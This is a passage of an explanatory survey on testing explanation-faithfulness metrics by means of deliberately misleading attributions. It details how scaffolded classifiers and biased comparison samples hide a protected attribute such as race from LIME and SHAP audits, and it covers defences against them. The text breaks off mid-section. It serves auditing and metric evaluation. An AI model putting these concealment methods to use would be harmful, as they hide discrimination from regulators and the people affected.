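# Testing attribution metrics on deliberately misleading explanations

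## What attribution metrics measure and why they need cases with a known answer

In machine learning, an *attribution* is an explanation that scores how important each input feature was to one prediction. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, for example, the attribution gives separate scores to the applicant's debt, income and job history. An *explainer* is a method that produces attributions, and the best known are LIME, SHAP and gradient maps. Explainers often give different answers for the same prediction, so researchers have developed *evaluation metrics*, which score the quality of an attribution. Most metrics are meant to measure *faithfulness*, which is how accurately the attribution reflects what the model relied on.

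Testing a metric requires predictions whose correct attribution is already known. Ordinary models don't supply these, but research on deception does. Several research groups have built models and inputs whose attributions hide what the model really uses, often a *protected attribute*, which is a feature such as race or gender that a decision should not be based on. These groups mostly wanted to show that explainers can fail, but they also know what they hid, so other researchers can use their models to check whether the metrics detect the deception.

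US law requires a creditor that denies an application to tell the applicant the principal reasons, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors that went into the decision (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). Congress wanted the notices partly to discourage discrimination, reasoning that a lender who must explain a refusal is less likely to refuse on bad grounds. Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed choosing the reasons with a calculation closely related to SHAP. An attribution that reported debt when the model had used race would hide the kind of discrimination the notices were meant to discourage.

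### One loan decision, three explainers

Take a toy model with three inputs: debt $d$, income $i$ and years in the current job $j$. Each input counts standard deviations from the average applicant, so zero means average. The output is the model's probability that the bank should deny the loan:

$$s = 0.50 + 0.15\,d - 0.10\,i - 0.02\,j$$

An applicant has debt two standard deviations above average, income one below, and job tenure one above. Her score is 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.88, and the bank turns her down. A real model would need a curve to keep scores between 0 and 1, but a straight line keeps the arithmetic easy. The model is simple enough to understand without an explainer, so readers can check every number below by hand.

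Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which treats the model as a black box and fits a simpler model around one input. It makes artificial applicants by altering the real one, runs the model on each, and weights the results by closeness. For an artificial applicant $z$ at distance $D$ from the real applicant $x$, the weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where the user picks the width $\sigma$. LIME then looks for the linear model $g$ with the smallest weighted error,

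$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(s(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,$$

subject to a cap on how many features $g$ may use. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues made their alterations by switching off words in a text or patches of an image; for a table of numbers, random noise on the values does the same job. The toy model is itself a straight line, so LIME in this form recovers its slopes: 0.15 for debt, −0.10 for income, −0.02 for job tenure.

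SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who took over a formula that game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. Write $v(S)$ for the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and $F$ for the set of all features. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

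The score for feature $i$ is the change in expected output when that feature is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. For a linear model with independent features, each score is the feature's slope times its deviation from its mean, which gives the applicant 0.30 for debt, 0.10 for income and −0.02 for job tenure. Adding these to the average output of 0.50 gives 0.88 again.

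The number of subsets doubles with every extra feature, so practical versions estimate the sum. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) covers several of these estimates, including KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted linear regression much as LIME does. Practical versions usually approximate $v(S)$ too, and this matters more here. Computing it properly requires knowing how the unknown features vary given the known ones, but the usual approximation assumes that features are independent and fills the gaps with values from other people's records. This can produce a twenty-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Such inputs are *off-manifold*, meaning that real data does not contain these combinations, while *on-manifold* inputs resemble real data. LIME's noise also produces off-manifold inputs, so both explainers depend partly on how the model behaves on them. A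 *scaffolded classifier* exploits this by applying one rule to real data and another to an explainer's artificial points.

A gradient map needs access to the inside of the model. It records the derivative $\partial s/\partial x_i$ for each input, which is how fast the output would change if that input changed slightly. For an image, this gives one number per pixel, shown as a heat map. On the toy model, the derivatives are 0.15, −0.10 and −0.02 for every applicant. Common variants multiply the gradient by the input value (Gradient × Input), average it over noisy copies of the input (SmoothGrad), or accumulate it along a path from a neutral input to the real one (Integrated Gradients).

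### The metrics

Suppose the bank receives two attributions for the denied applicant. The debt-first attribution ranks debt, then income, then job tenure, as all three explainers do. The job-first attribution reverses that order. In this example, removing a feature means setting it to the average.

Deletion curves remove features in order of claimed importance and track the output. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) explains that a good attribution removes the essential parts first, so the output should drop steeply and the area under the curve should be small. With the debt-first attribution, the output runs 0.88, 0.58, 0.48, 0.50. With the job-first attribution, it runs 0.88, 0.90, 0.80, 0.50, rising at first because the job was the only feature in the applicant's favour. Insertion curves start from the neutral input and restore features in the same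 order, and a fast rise scores well.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from work on text, where the tester deletes words. Let $S_k$ be the top $k$ features, $x^{\setminus S_k}$ the input without them, and $x^{S_k}$ the input with nothing else. Then

$$\mathrm{COMP}_k = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S_k}), \qquad \mathrm{SUFF}_k = s(x) - s(x^{S_k}).$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important features should lower the probability of the predicted class. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because if the top features are enough to support the prediction, keeping only those features should barely lower that probability.

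PGI and PGU, the prediction gaps on important and unimportant features, nudge values where the other metrics remove them. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for explainers, define them as

$$\mathrm{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lvert s(x)-s(x')\rvert\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{PGU}_k = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lvert s(x)-s(x'')\rvert\bigr],$$

where $x'$ adds a little Gaussian noise to the top $k$ features and $x''$ adds it to all the others. A faithful attribution should have a high PGI and a low PGU. *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) distinguishes two versions of PGI in circulation, one for a single set of important features and one that averages over many sets, so published figures are not always comparable.

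For the denied applicant, with $k = 1$ where it applies and noise of 0.1 standard deviations, the scores are:

| Metric | Better | Debt-first | Job-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | low | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Insertion area | high | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Comprehensiveness | high | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| Sufficiency | low | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| PGI | high | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| PGU | low | 0.008 | 0.014 |

All six metrics score the debt-first attribution better, as they should.

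With all of these metrics, changing a feature may create an applicant unlike anyone in the training data, and the model's output may then depend more on how unusual the applicant is than on the missing information. Remove and retrain (ROAR) is meant to avoid this problem. The tester removes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and reports the loss in accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}(m) - \mathrm{acc}(m_{-S_k})$, where $m$ is the old model and $m_{-S_k}$ the new one. A large loss counts in the attribution's favour. However, the new model is not the one whose decision needed explaining. If debt and income move together, the new model can recover from income most of the information it lost with debt, so that accuracy barely falls even though the old model relied heavily on debt. Retraining is even less suitable for a model rigged to deceive, because it discards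 the model that contains the trick.

Agreement metrics skip all this and compare the attribution with a reference $e^*$ that the tester takes to be correct. Feature agreement is the overlap of the two top-$k$ lists,

$$\mathrm{FA}_k = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(e) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(e^*)|}{k},$$

and rank correlation compares the whole orderings. With the toy model's coefficients as the reference, the debt-first attribution gets a rank correlation of 1 and the job-first attribution gets −1. Agarwal and colleagues use coefficients in this way for logistic regression, a simple model whose weights anyone can read off. A neural network has no such list.

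Stability metrics ask for something else: similar inputs with the same prediction should get similar attributions. In OpenXAI, relative input stability is

$$\frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\lVert e_x \rVert}\;\max_{x'}\;\frac{\lVert e_x - e_{x'} \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert},$$

with $x'$ ranging over nearby inputs that get the same prediction, and low values are good. This is worth measuring, but it isn't faithfulness. An explainer that printed "job tenure" for every applicant would be perfectly stable. The error can run the other way too. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, cite a finding by Ju and colleagues that attributions sometimes shift because the model's reasoning has really changed, in which case the shift is correct.

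### Faithful is not the same as convincing

*Plausibility* is how convincing an attribution looks to people, or how well it matches human annotations. A typical measure computes the overlap between the words or pixels an annotator marked as relevant and those the attribution ranks highest. The calculation resembles feature agreement, but the reference is a person's judgment of what should matter, and the model may have relied on features that a person would consider irrelevant.

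Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it was relying on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. An annotator would have marked the theological vocabulary instead, so this attribution would score badly on any plausibility measure. But it was useful because it showed the developers that the classifier would fail elsewhere.

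A deliberately misleading attribution, by contrast, looks sensible but misrepresents what the model used. A lender who wants to hide the use of race in refusing loans will choose an attribution that points to a plausible reason, such as debt. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) criticize evaluations of image explainers because they often reward an attribution for highlighting the "correct" region whether or not the model used it. Such evaluations cannot detect a misleading attribution that looks sensible.

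### Why nobody can check a metric on an ordinary model

The true attributions for a realistic model are unknown, which is why metrics are needed and also why their scores are hard to check. If PGI gives LIME a better score than SHAP on a neural network, LIME may be more faithful, or PGI may be wrong.

One tempting fix is to generate synthetic data, so that the tester knows which features determine the labels. Agarwal and colleagues explain why this can go wrong. Say the labels depend only on features A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model can learn to predict from C and D and still be very accurate. An attribution that names C and D is then right about the model, and the tester marks it wrong, because the tester knew the truth about the data and assumed that the model had learned it. (Their own generator makes the features independent to close this gap.)

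Another fix is to check whether metrics and explainers support each other, but this is circular, as Rawal and colleagues argue formally. Many metrics generate artificial neighbours $n$ of an input $x$, use the attribution $I$ to predict the model's output at each one as $m(x) + I\cdot(n-x)$, and add up the errors. An explainer that picks the $I$ with the smallest total error gets the best possible score by construction. With squared errors and Gaussian neighbours, that explainer is LIME. It becomes the gradient as the noise shrinks towards zero, and SHAP with a different choice of neighbours. So a metric of this type measures closeness to one particular explainer. Rawal and colleagues put PGI in the same family because it relies on the same kind of artificial neighbours. This is a bit loose, since PGI measures how far the output moves and not how well a linear prediction fits it. Manna and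 Sett, again following Ju and colleagues, make the same complaint that a metric ends up serving as its own ground truth about metrics that remove words from text.

The toy model shows this happening even though it has only three coefficients, all of them known. A second applicant has nearly average debt (0.2 standard deviations above), income two standard deviations below average, and average job tenure. The model outputs 0.73, and the bank denies her too. SHAP ranks income first, giving it 0.20 and debt 0.03. The gradient map gives every applicant the same slopes, so it ranks debt first. The income-first attribution scores higher on comprehensiveness (0.20 against 0.03), but the debt-first attribution scores higher on PGI (0.012 against 0.008). Each metric gives the higher score to the explainer whose calculation most resembles its own. SHAP and comprehensiveness both compare the applicant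 with an average one, while the gradient map and PGI both measure the effect of small changes to her inputs.

The same thing probably explains some surprising scores in OpenXAI. On a logistic regression model for home-equity credit data, plain gradients got a perfect feature agreement of 1.000, while SHAP got 0.195, not much above the 0.149 of an explainer that assigns scores at random. The reference was the list of coefficients, and the gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients, so gradients were almost certain to score well. SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the applicant's distance from the average, so it measures something different, and its low score doesn't show that it is nearly useless. On an income dataset in the same benchmark, Integrated Gradients matched the coefficients perfectly and LIME did not, yet LIME had the slightly better PGI, 0.126 against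 0.124. The gap is tiny, but anyone who takes the coefficients as the truth has to conclude that PGI ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur even with a simple model. They construct a score over four yes-or-no features, where switching a feature on never lowers the score. They construct three attributions for one input and compare them on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and *infidelity*, the mean squared gap between the output changes an attribution predicts and the changes that occur. A different attribution does best on each metric, and the one with a perfect infidelity of zero does worst on the other two.

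They argue that "faithful" doesn't specify exactly what an attribution claims, that different metrics interpret it differently, and that the right choice depends on what the explanation is for. They therefore don't conclude that the metrics are broken. Their view seems correct for the second loan applicant, because "What would move her score?" and "What sets her apart from the average applicant?" are both fair questions with different answers. The view is less helpful to an auditor who suspects that an attribution is hiding something and needs to know whether the metric would detect it. That auditor needs a case where the reasonable questions all have the same answer.

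### What a manipulated model adds

A *manipulated model* is a model altered so that its attributions mislead while its predictions on real data stay nearly the same. Suppose a lender builds a model that decides every real application by race alone, but rigs it so that SHAP ranks job tenure first. Job tenure is then the *foil feature*, the harmless feature that a manipulated model makes look important.

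The tester now knows the correct answer. The lender wrote the rule, so the correct attribution for a real applicant is race. The setup also supplies a misleading attribution, job tenure. This mostly settles the disagreement over the second applicant, because job tenure contributes nothing on real applicants, whether one considers small changes in the inputs or distance from the average. Some disagreement remains because the trick works by making the model respond to job tenure on artificial inputs, and a defender of SHAP could argue that this response counts. A later section covers that objection.

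A transparent model such as the toy also has a known answer, at least for the first applicant, but that case can't show whether a metric tracks the truth or only the explainer. All six metrics in the table got it right, and so did all three explainers. When the explainer is correct, the two kinds of metric give the same result. A manipulated model misleads the explainer, so the two kinds should then give different scores.

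In this literature, "manipulation" can mean altering the model, the input or the explanation. The lender above altered the model. An attacker can instead alter only the input, for instance by changing an image so slightly that the predicted class stays the same while the heat map moves elsewhere. Manna and Sett also alter inputs, but their altered sentences flip the prediction, so a faithful attribution should change, and they test whether it does. A manipulator can also tamper with only the explanation, by writing an attribution solely to score well on a known metric.

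The evaluator's own settings can also be manipulated. Wickstrøm and colleagues compared three explainers on images of handwritten digits, using a deletion-type metric on which lower scores are better. When they replaced the removed pixels with random noise, the plain gradient map scored 20.23, KernelSHAP 23.94, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network's layers, came last with 25.19. When they blurred the pixels instead, layer-wise relevance propagation came first with 19.31, ahead of the gradient map at 22.96 and KernelSHAP at 24.87. Both ways of removing pixels are common in published work, and without a known answer we can't tell which gave the right ranking. Someone who wants a favoured explainer to win can search the accepted settings for a combination that improves its score and worsens its rivals'.

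Manipulation can cause two separate failures, whatever the manipulator changes. The explainer can output an attribution that leaves out what the model used, and the metric can give a wrong attribution a better score than the correct one. If SHAP ranks job tenure first for the race-only model and PGI scores that attribution below the correct one, SHAP has failed but PGI has worked correctly. In the digit experiment, nobody tampered with an explainer, and only the scores changed.

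This leads to the basic pass condition for a metric $q$. For the same model $m$, the same input $x$ and the same settings,

$$q(x, m, e_{\text{correct}}) > q(x, m, e_{\text{misleading}}),$$

with the sign reversed for metrics on which low is good. A tie is a failure. Rawal and colleagues apply the condition to averages over many inputs, and they write both attributions by hand: one puts the protected attribute on top, the other the foil. That way the result doesn't depend on how thoroughly an explainer happened to be fooled. They also propose a metric of their own, AXE, which scores an attribution by how well its top features, looked up in real data, recover the model's prediction.

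The condition is easy to meet. A metric that scored at random would meet it on about half of all pairs, so a serious test needs many pairs and a count of successes, which *diagnosticity* provides. A metric that always gave race the top score would meet it every time on the race-only model but fail on an honest model that ignores race and decides by job tenure.

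## Building a classifier that hides a protected attribute from LIME and SHAP

The race-only lender from the last section needs a scaffolded classifier. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows how to build one. In its scenario, an organisation wants to use a biased model for bail, parole or credit decisions and must let regulators query it first. The regulators can't see inside the model, so they run LIME or SHAP and check whether race or gender ranks among the most important features.

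### Two rules and a detector

A scaffolded classifier $e$ has three parts. A biased rule $f$ uses only the protected attribute, and a harmless rule $\psi$ uses only the foil feature. A detector classifies each incoming record as real or artificial, which determines the rule that produces the output:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector classifies } x \text{ as real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

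The detector is an ordinary classifier that Slack and colleagues trained on a mixture of real records and artificial ones, generated the way each explainer generates them. LIME's records are easy to detect because its noise ignores how values are correlated in real people. One dataset and LIME's altered copies of it still looked very different when the researchers reduced them to two dimensions and plotted them.

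Suppose the lender's foil is job tenure, and LIME is used to explain why the lender refused one Black applicant. Her record is real, so the refusal came from $f$. To explain it, LIME makes noisy copies of her record, but the detector classifies these as artificial, so $\psi$ scores them by job tenure. When LIME fits its linear model to these scores, job tenure predicts them and race doesn't, so job tenure comes first in the attribution.

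Race is the only input to $f$, so it is the correct attribution for every real record that the detector classifies correctly. For SHAP, though, the detector makes quite a few mistakes.

### Results on three datasets

Slack and colleagues built scaffolded classifiers on three public datasets. The COMPAS dataset describes 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and is named after a risk score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 US communities, and German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants. The biased rule used race for COMPAS, the white share of the population for Communities and Crime, and gender for German Credit.

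For COMPAS and Communities and Crime, the foils were one or two synthetic features uncorrelated with race. With one foil, $\psi$ predicted 1 when the foil was 1. With two, it predicted 1 when exactly one of them was 1. For German Credit, the foil was a feature already in the data, the loan rate as a percentage of income. Each classifier was built on 90% of the records, and the explainers were run on the other 10%.

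The LIME column below gives the share of test records on which LIME ranked the foil first. The two SHAP columns give the share on which the manipulation removed the protected attribute from first place. The last column gives the share of real test records on which the classifier built against SHAP produced the same output as $f$.

| Dataset | LIME, one foil | SHAP, one foil | SHAP, two foils | Agreement with $f$ (SHAP version) |
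|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | – | 80% |

The German Credit test set has only about 100 applicants, so the gap between 91% and 85% there comes down to about six people.

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and every other feature zero when it explained the plain biased rule. When it explained the scaffolded classifier with one foil, it gave race zero and the foil 0.42. The size stayed the same because each rule makes a yes-or-no decision based on a single feature, and the sign only reflects how each feature is coded. Nothing in the second attribution looks suspicious, even though race still determines the defendant's classification.

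Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. The attacks worked about as well when Slack and colleagues changed how widely LIME samples and how many typical records SHAP uses for comparison. An auditor who only adjusts the settings of one explainer would probably miss the manipulation, and running a second explainer would be a better check.

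The biased rules are unrealistic, since no real lender would decide by race alone, but their simplicity is useful for a test because it leaves one correct answer. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, repeated the construction on cybersecurity data with more realistic rules. Their biased rule was a model trained on all the features, including a protected one, and their harmless rule was a model trained without the protected feature. On data about fraudulent shopping sites, LIME always ranked the protected feature third for the biased model, but the feature dropped out of the top five for the scaffolded model. They report similar success on their other three datasets. These models are less useful for testing, though, because the protected feature is only one of several that matter and nobody specified its correct rank.

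### Why a second foil changes SHAP's answer

Using two foils instead of one makes the attack less effective at hiding the protected attribute from SHAP, even though a second foil would seem to make hiding easier. Slack and colleagues attribute the drop to SHAP's additivity, which requires its scores to sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. When no single feature is the most informative, SHAP spreads this total over several features.

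If each foil is a fair coin flip, using two foils instead of one halves each foil's attribution. The harmless rule outputs 1 half the time, so its average output is 0.5, and the attributions for a record with output 1 sum to 0.5. A single foil gets all of it. With two foils under exclusive-or, revealing the first leaves the expected output at 0.5, because the other is still a coin flip, and revealing the second raises it to 1. Each foil comes second in half of the possible orders, so each gets 0.25.

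Race still gets some credit because the detector misses some artificial records. To rank first under SHAP, race needs a score above roughly 0.5 with one foil, but only above roughly 0.25 with two. LIME, unlike SHAP, has no fixed total to divide among the features, and it ranked the two foils in the top two places on nearly all records. A later workshop paper, *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021), again reports a 100% success rate against LIME on COMPAS with either one foil or two.

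The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence that a second foil makes SHAP harder to fool is mixed. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, rebuilt the attack and ran it against unmodified SHAP. On COMPAS, the attack displaced race on 57% of test records with one foil and 67% with two, the reverse of the original pattern. On Communities and Crime, the results were nearly the same, at 82% and 79%. The COMPAS test set has over 600 records, so chance can't easily explain the drop from the original 84% to 57% with one foil. Some difference between the two implementations probably matters more than the number of foils.

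### How often race really decides

A scaffolded classifier is a good test case only if it applies the biased rule $f$ to real records. To check this, Slack and colleagues measured *fidelity*, which is how often the classifier agreed with $f$ on the test set. Fidelity was 100% on all three datasets for the classifiers built against LIME. For those built against SHAP, it was 91% on COMPAS, 80% on German Credit and 75% on Communities and Crime.

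SHAP's artificial records are harder to recognise because they keep some of the applicant's real values. The detector sometimes mistakes one for a real record, so the classifier applies the biased rule and SHAP gives race more credit. The detector also mistakes some real records for artificial ones. The harmless rule then decides those real cases, and SHAP is correct to attribute them to the foil.

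The fidelity figures understate how often real records were sent to the foil. A foil that behaves like a coin flip agrees with $f$ half the time by chance, so the share of real records sent to it is about twice the disagreement rate. By this estimate, the foil classified about 18% of real records on COMPAS and about 50% on Communities and Crime. The German Credit foil isn't a coin flip, so we can say only that it classified at least 20%. On Communities and Crime, where the attack fooled SHAP 100% of the time, SHAP's answer was therefore probably correct for about half the records.

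Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja rebuilt the attack on COMPAS and directly measured the share of real records that the biased rule handled. It was 98% when the attack targeted LIME and 80% when it targeted SHAP with one foil. The SHAP figure is close to the 82% estimated for the original experiment.

Slack and colleagues also tested how the detector's accuracy affects the attack. They trained a range of detectors on COMPAS and graded each by its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. LIME kept ranking race first until the F1 score reached about 0.8, and beyond that it was very vulnerable. The attack began to work against SHAP at about 0.45, but its effect grew gradually, and hiding race completely took a very accurate detector. Partial success against SHAP is therefore normal, and a tester shouldn't assume that the attack fully succeeded on every record in such a dataset.

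The tester can easily fix this because she owns the detector, so she can record which rule produced each output and drop the real records that went to $\psi$. Checking only that the output matches $f$ is not enough, because the coin flip matches half the time. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja similarly reported separate results, in one experiment, for the records on which the biased rule had decided. The classifiers built against LIME need little or no such cleaning, so they are the better default when the tester writes the two competing attributions by hand and doesn't need to fool SHAP.

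A model can also mislead SHAP-like methods while keeping nearly all of its original predictions. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) starts with a network trained on income data in which the value of "sex" adds directly to a person's income. Further training on off-manifold points alone reversed the effect of sex at those points, while the network's predictions stayed the same on over 99% of test points. Several existing versions of Shapley values then gave sex much less importance or a negative score. This agreement is much higher than the 75% to 91% above, but sex is only one of several influences in that network, so the correct attribution is less obvious than for a rule that uses only race.

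### Sampling that defeats the construction

The trick depends on artificial records being distinguishable from real ones, so the natural defence is to generate more realistic ones. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Capel and colleagues, 2020) replaces LIME's random noise with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. One generates records, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The second network also discards unconvincing records before LIME fits its line.

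Against the original attack, plain LIME never ranked the protected attribute first on any of the three datasets. With the new sampling and the filter, LIME ranked it first on 99.9% of COMPAS records, 61% of German Credit records and 7% of Communities and Crime records. When Saito and colleagues let the attacker train the detector on the same generator, these figures fell to 84%, 29% and 6%. Although the protected attribute rarely ranked first on Communities and Crime, it was in the top ten of 100 features on more than 80% of records in both settings, so an auditor who read further down the list would usually see it.

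Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja ran a broader comparison that covered three generators and tested SHAP as well as LIME. Their best generator overall models the data with an ensemble of random decision trees. The table shows the share of test records on which each explainer ranked the protected attribute first when the attack used one foil. In the last column, the attacker trained the detector on records from the same generator.

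| Explainer and dataset | Original sampling | Tree-based sampling | Tree-based sampling, adapted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, COMPAS | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LIME, German Credit | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| LIME, Communities and Crime | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SHAP, COMPAS | 43% | 93% | 20% |
| SHAP, German Credit | 10% | 28% | 0% |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime | 18% | 24% | 0% |

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja claim in their abstract that better sampling "prevents malicious manipulations", which overstates these results. It works for LIME on two datasets, and for SHAP on COMPAS if the attacker doesn't know about it. On Communities and Crime, it did not help LIME. They suspect that the features in that dataset depend on each other too closely for the generators to reproduce. For example, the population shares of different groups must add up to one, and a detector can learn to spot records where they don't.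 A variant that generates records near the one being explained raised SHAP's figure on this dataset to 65%, but an attacker who had trained on the tree-based generator cut it to 3%.

The last column is also hard to interpret as a measure of faithfulness. An adapted attacker has to train a detector on very realistic artificial records, and the detector then misclassifies many real records as artificial. On COMPAS, the biased rule therefore decided only 54% of real cases in the LIME version and 43% in the SHAP version. A perfect explainer would rank race first on roughly those shares of records. LIME's 100% therefore includes many defendants whose outcome depended on the foil, and SHAP's 20% should be compared with about 43% rather than 100%. The model is also less useful to the attacker, because it discriminates in only about half of its decisions.

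They also tested IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by repeatedly swapping in values from real records and averaging the results, without fitting a regression. With its original sampling and one foil, IME ranked the protected attribute first on 77% of COMPAS records and 67% of German Credit records, far more than SHAP did, but on only 8% of Communities and Crime records. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so SHAP's failures here come partly from how it estimates them.

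Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, keep the artificial records and examine the model's answers to them. Their method compares each answer with the outputs for the most similar records in a reference set that the auditor collects, and it flags answers that the neighbours make unlikely. If similar real defendants get outputs that follow race and the artificial copies get outputs that follow something else, the copies stand out. They report that this exposes the hidden features to both LIME and SHAP on real data. (The same flags can also show that a model is concealing something, which a later section covers.) They list three other methods that weaken the scaffolding attack:

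- Neighborhood SHAP draws its comparison records from people similar to the applicant.
- CLIME restricts LIME's artificial records with constraints that an expert writes by hand, and it needs discrete data.
- EMaP alters records in directions that preserve the overall shape of the data.

Other researchers have changed the definition of the Shapley value so that off-manifold behaviour no longer counts. The method in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) uses feature values that fit together in real data. In its experiment, a model altered to suppress sex had an ordinary Shapley value of zero for that feature, even though it behaved much like the original model on real data. The on-manifold values were similar for both models. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes ignoring the model's output outside a chosen region, such as where real data is common.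 *Threading the Needle* also introduces a variant, JBshap, which still gave sex its importance after the off-manifold training. These methods resist the attack largely by assuming that only behaviour on realistic inputs matters, and a later section examines whether that assumption is right.

### Leaving the model alone and biasing the comparison sample

All of these defences assume that the auditor has data that hasn't been manipulated. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend that the law give inspectors access to a sensitive model's training data, partly because the generators have to learn from it. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) show that if the auditor doesn't have this access, the company can mislead SHAP without changing the model.

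Their auditor already knows that the model's outputs differ between two groups and wants to know why. She uses SHAP to compare members of one group, the foreground $\mathcal{F}$, with members of the other, the background $\mathcal{B}$. Averaged over both groups, the scores $\Phi_i$ add up to the gap in outcomes:

$$\sum_i \Phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{F}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{B}}[f(x)]$$

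Here $f$ is the model under audit, without scaffolding. The auditor blocks the model if the protected attribute accounts for a large share of the gap. For privacy reasons, the company gives her only a sample of each group, and it picks the background sample to make that share as small as possible. The auditor has the model's outputs for everyone, so she can test whether the sample's outputs look typical. The company therefore chooses records whose outputs, taken together, resemble those of the full group.

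Suppose a model gives a denial score of 0.6 to Black applicants with high debt and 0.2 to everybody else. A Black applicant with high debt differs from a white applicant with high debt only in race, so SHAP attributes the whole gap of 0.4 to race. She differs from a white applicant with low debt in both race and debt, and the score rises only once both have changed, so SHAP attributes 0.2 to each. If half of the white applicants have high debt, a representative sample of them gives race 0.3 and debt 0.1. A sample containing only white applicants with low debt gives each feature 0.2. Every white applicant has a score of 0.2, so the auditor's test on outputs can't tell the two samples apart. The auditor would see the problem at once if she could compare the debts in the sample with those of all white applicants.

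Laberge and colleagues ran 46 such attacks on four datasets, using neural networks, random forests and boosted trees. The attacks cut the protected attribute's score by a median of about 90% on COMPAS and on a bank marketing dataset, and about 50% on Adult Income and on Communities and Crime. The auditor's statistical tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation. The attack was designed to hide only one protected attribute at a time, and it works only on versions of SHAP that ignore correlations between features.

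Mia and Pritom also tried this attack on their cybersecurity data and got weaker results. The effect was strongest with the SHAP explainers designed for linear models and deep networks. With Tree SHAP and Kernel SHAP, the protected feature's importance stayed stable while that of other features changed. This is hard to reconcile with Laberge and colleagues' results, some of which came from Tree SHAP. A tester should therefore confirm that the biased sample changed the attribution before using it as a misleading explanation.

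A scaffolded classifier gives the tester a misleading attribution, but it also behaves strangely on artificial inputs, which many metrics rely on. If such a metric rates the foil as better, the model's odd behaviour may be the only reason. Biased sampling avoids this problem because it uses an ordinary model with no second rule. The tester can score two attributions for the same model, one from an honest sample and one from a biased sample, and check whether the metric rates the honest one as better.

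A metric's result also depends on where its replacement values come from. Suppose a metric removes a feature by substituting values from the comparison sample. In the small model above, with an honest sample, removing race lowers the applicant's score by 0.4 and removing debt lowers it by 0.2 on average. With the biased sample, both removals lower it by 0.4. A metric that uses the company's sample would therefore reproduce the company's bias and fail to flag an attribution that rates race and debt equally.

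The correct attributions are less certain here than for a race-only rule. Laberge and colleagues' models learned from data, so no written rule specifies which features they use, and the reference is the SHAP output from an unmanipulated sample. If a metric scores the reference higher, that may show only that the metric favors SHAP's output. The manipulation also targets averages over whole groups, while most metrics score one prediction at a time. A tester could avoid both problems by biasing the comparison sample for a model with a known rule, like the small one above, and scoring the attributions for individual applicants.

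## Building networks and inputs with misleading gradient maps

A scaffolded classifier works against LIME and SHAP because both explainers run the model on artificial records that a detector can recognise. A plain gradient map uses only the real record, so there are no artificial records to detect. Misleading it requires changing the gradient at real records, and five papers from 2017 to 2020 established two ways to do this. One is to retrain the network so that its gradients change while its predictions stay roughly the same. The other is to keep the network unchanged and alter the input slightly, moving it to a nearby point where the gradient is different.

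### Retraining the network

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $w$ until a prediction loss is small. The manipulator adds a penalty on the attributions:

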